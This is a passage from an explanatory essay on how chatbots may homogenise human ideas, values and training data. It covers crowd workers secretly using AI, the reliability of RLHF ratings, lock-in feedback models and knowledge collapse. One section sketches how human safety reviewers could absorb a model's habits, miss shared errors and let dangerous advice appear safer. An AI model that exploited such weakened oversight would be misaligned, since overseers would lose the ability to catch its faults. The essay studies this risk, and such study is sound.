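Later studies have found similar effects. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas people developed with ChatGPT were more similar to one another than ideas from unaided brainstorming. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's variety as GPT-4's essays. Because GPT-4 wrote those essays on its own, this result is weaker evidence about how models affect people.

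The loss of variety is not inevitable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having ten AI personas produce 300 plots for writers to use, which reduced the loss. In a 2024 experiment with more than 800 people, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found that seeing many AI ideas increased the variety of people's own ideas but did not make individual ideas more creative. As *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out, most studies have tested only a few fixed arrangements of tasks, models and users, so the average effect in everyday use is still unknown.

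The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study could also see the AI's suggestions as they wrote. Their stories therefore don't show whether people keep having similar ideas after they stop using the chatbot, which would matter more for the supply of independent human writing.

### Human judgement at second hand

The people whom developers pay for examples and ratings may pass some of the work to a model. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Using a detector they had trained for this task, they estimated that the workers had used AI to produce 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. With so few summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The detector did at least classify as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

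*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on another platform, Prolific, estimated that about 30% of workers used AI. Asking workers not to use AI and showing the text as an image they couldn't copy reduced the rate from 28% to 16%. The AI summaries were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the essential keywords. They might therefore please a developer who wanted good summaries, but they would mislead one who wanted to learn how people summarise.

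Newer estimates vary even more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use such as pasted answers. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. The tasks and methods differed from those in the earlier studies, so the figures don't establish a trend, but they do show that a developer can't assume any single rate of AI use in "human" data.

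Some researchers knowingly leave AI-written answers from crowd workers in their data. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and about one in seven of the 44 had left some in the data without marking them. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. AI companies have the problem too. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work.

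Developers also replace human ratings with AI ratings on purpose. In training from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores the chatbot's answers. With AI feedback, a model makes the choices instead. In one version, Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a model interprets them case by case to criticise and compare answers.

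Human and AI feedback can work well together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that AI labelling under human guidance gave better results than people or models working alone. For mathematics and code, it considered models more reliable than annotators who might not know the subject. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a method that needs less human labelling, and warns that the method may amplify the biases of its judges.

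Human ratings are a less reliable standard than this comparison suggests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from the context. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

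Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. AI judges usually caught such swaps, but missed more than half when they no longer had access to their earlier reasoning. When Wu corrupted between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models, the strength of the reward signal halved but the standard accuracy score hardly changed. A developer who relied on that score could therefore lose much of the human judgement in the data without noticing.

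### What happens when the influence runs both ways

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when people and a model learn from each other. In its mathematical version, one model and $N-1$ people all try to estimate the same quantity. In each round, every person makes a new, slightly inaccurate observation. The model combines everyone's beliefs, giving each the weight $\lambda_1$, and each person adds the model's answer to their own evidence with the weight $\lambda_2$. People don't realise that the model's answer already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again.

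On each trip from the people to the model and back, the weight of the old evidence changes by a factor of $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the truth if this product is at most 1, and settles on a wrong value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. After 50 round trips, an echo of old evidence weighs about 14,000 times as much as it did at first. People's own evidence has grown only in proportion to the number of rounds, so new observations barely affect what anyone believes.

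Two things make this result less alarming. First, a "wrong" value is any value that isn't exactly right. The average of 100 people's first observations typically has a tenth of one person's error, so a group could get stuck on an answer that is nearly correct. Second, the threshold depends on the model treating its users as independent sources. If it counted their average as a single opinion, $(N-1)\lambda_1$ would be 1, and the group would lock in only if people trusted the model more than their own evidence.

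Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, using 100 copies of a small GPT model in place of people. The copies held views on four political and social topics and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised what they all believed. On every topic, their views converged near one end of the scale. But the copies never received new evidence from outside, and a language model told to trust an authority may defer to it more easily than a person would.

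Researchers analysed about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. An update can also change what people use a chatbot for, so a drop in variety doesn't show that their beliefs have narrowed.

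*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a different cause, which is that people use AI to save effort. They can explore the full range of knowledge at full cost or ask an AI that is cheaper but leaves out the tail, where the rarer knowledge lies. What they learn becomes public knowledge. In the main simulation, a 20% discount on the AI's answers leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount does. According to The Decoder, the damage compounds when each generation assumes that what the last one preserved is all that is worth knowing. The damage also depends on people underestimating the tail, and they can prevent much of it by seeking out unusual sources.

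Effort is also central to the economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). When people work something out for themselves, they add a little to what everyone knows. For example, when a programmer asks about an error on a public forum, others can find the answer later, but a chatbot's answer usually stays private. If AI advice replaces enough of this effort, shared knowledge can shrink until even good advice is less useful.

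*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but points out that the outcome depends on how much people reduce their effort, which nobody measured for the model. It also doubts the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. The mathematical results of 2026 support that doubt, at least in fields where someone can check the answers.

### Would a greater variety of models help?

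If the narrowing comes from everyone learning from the same few models, more varied models might slow it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tested this without including people. The researchers divided a collection of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, the copies generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies again for the next round.

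A single model predicted real Wikipedia text best over the first two or three rounds, because it had seen all the original data. Over ten rounds, four models did better on average. With larger models run for ten rounds, sixteen did best. Adding 10% real text in each round reduced the advantage of many models but didn't remove it.

One reason is that each of the sixteen models trained on only a sixteenth of the text, and a smaller amount of bad text does less harm. The researchers accept this as part of the explanation, but their further tests suggest it isn't all of it. They also measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia, not how many different ideas survived. In practice, more companies may not add much variety, since models from different developers already give similar answers to open-ended questions.

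### How this could become a serious risk

In *Self-improvement or self-deception?* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the columnist Jacqueline Cartier writes that in a recursive system "human values are not replaced; they are rewritten". Her claim expresses a fear but is not evidence for it. Several things would have to happen for it to come true, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

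A feedback loop would require people to absorb the models' habits and their own judgements to then help train later models. Researchers have observed both steps on a small scale. The podcast study shows people adopting the models' words, and the studies of crowd workers show that model output enters data meant to record human judgement. There is no comparable evidence that chatbots have changed people's moral values over several years.

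Overseers would then have to judge new models by standards that earlier models had shaped. For example, a safety reviewer who reads confident, neatly organised chatbot answers every day may come to see that style as a sign of careful reasoning and mark down a hesitant answer that is correct. This is still conjecture, but it is plausible because people pick up a chatbot's words without noticing and raters often build their preferences from context. Nobody seems to have followed a group of reviewers for long enough to find out whether this happens.

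If it did happen, shared errors would become hard to see. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses a tenth of those, so dangerous advice gets through in 1% of cases. If the reviewer has learned from the model to see nothing wrong with half of the dangerous advice, and still misses a tenth of the rest, it gets through in 5.5% of cases. The reviewer now flags 4.5% of cases instead of 9%, so the model appears to have become safer.

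In the earlier loop with a biased verifier, the verifier's standard stayed fixed. Suppose instead that the right standard is 0, the reviewer starts there, and the model starts at 3. In each round, the model moves halfway towards the reviewer and the reviewer moves a tenth of the way towards the model. They end up agreeing at 0.5. The model has improved a great deal, but the reviewer is now wrong and no longer has a disagreement to investigate. This example only illustrates how errors could become shared, and nobody has measured how fast real reviewers move.

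Values could narrow in a similar way without anyone choosing it. A developer trains a chatbot on the answers most raters like, its users come to see those answers as normal, and some of them become the next raters. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that models influence which subjects people consider important, and that a few companies could gain a great deal of this power. Qiu and colleagues' simulation shows views narrowing among copies of a model, but their evidence from real users is mixed, and narrowing across society as a whole remains conjecture.

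Large-scale harm is more speculative still. It would require institutions to rely on such models for important decisions and to lose the people who could recognise bad ones. For example, hospitals might let a model decide which patients to treat first, while the doctors who review its decisions have learned from the same model to discount a kind of pain that one group of patients reports. The danger would be greater if models also supervised other models, since even fewer people would then be able to object.

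### What keeps people different from the models

People still learn from the world directly. In the reviewer example, suppose that experience also pulls the reviewer a tenth of the way back towards the right standard each round. The reviewer and the model then both move slowly to 0, with the error eventually shrinking by about 8% a round. Le describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy what they knew from an AI or learn it for themselves. Copying took little effort, but it left the population no better off overall, because copied knowledge goes out of date. The population did become better off when people relearned something for themselves after a copy had failed.

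That only works if people can see that a copy has failed. A cook who follows a bad recipe notices when the bread doesn't rise, but someone who adopts a chatbot's view of how much we owe to strangers gets no such signal. Patients in the hospital example would know that their pain was real, so others could still discover the error if the patients had a way to complain and somebody listened.

Earlier media also made people more alike. Newspapers and broadcasters spread the same phrases to millions, and *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that writers already relied on the same top search results before chatbots existed. Societies still had plenty of disagreement. The feedback loop isn't entirely new, since broadcasters have long adjusted their programmes to audience ratings. But chatbots produce text far more cheaply, and they answer each person individually, so two people may not realise they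 got the same advice.

Cultures also keep producing new differences, partly because people dislike sounding like everyone else. The fall of "delve" is a good example, and it should reassure anyone who expects language to narrow without limit. But people who avoid a word because chatbots use it are still reacting to the models, and the frequency of "delve" ended up lower than it would otherwise have been. People also have to notice a habit before they can avoid it, and only 3% of the participants in Yakura and colleagues' picture game did.
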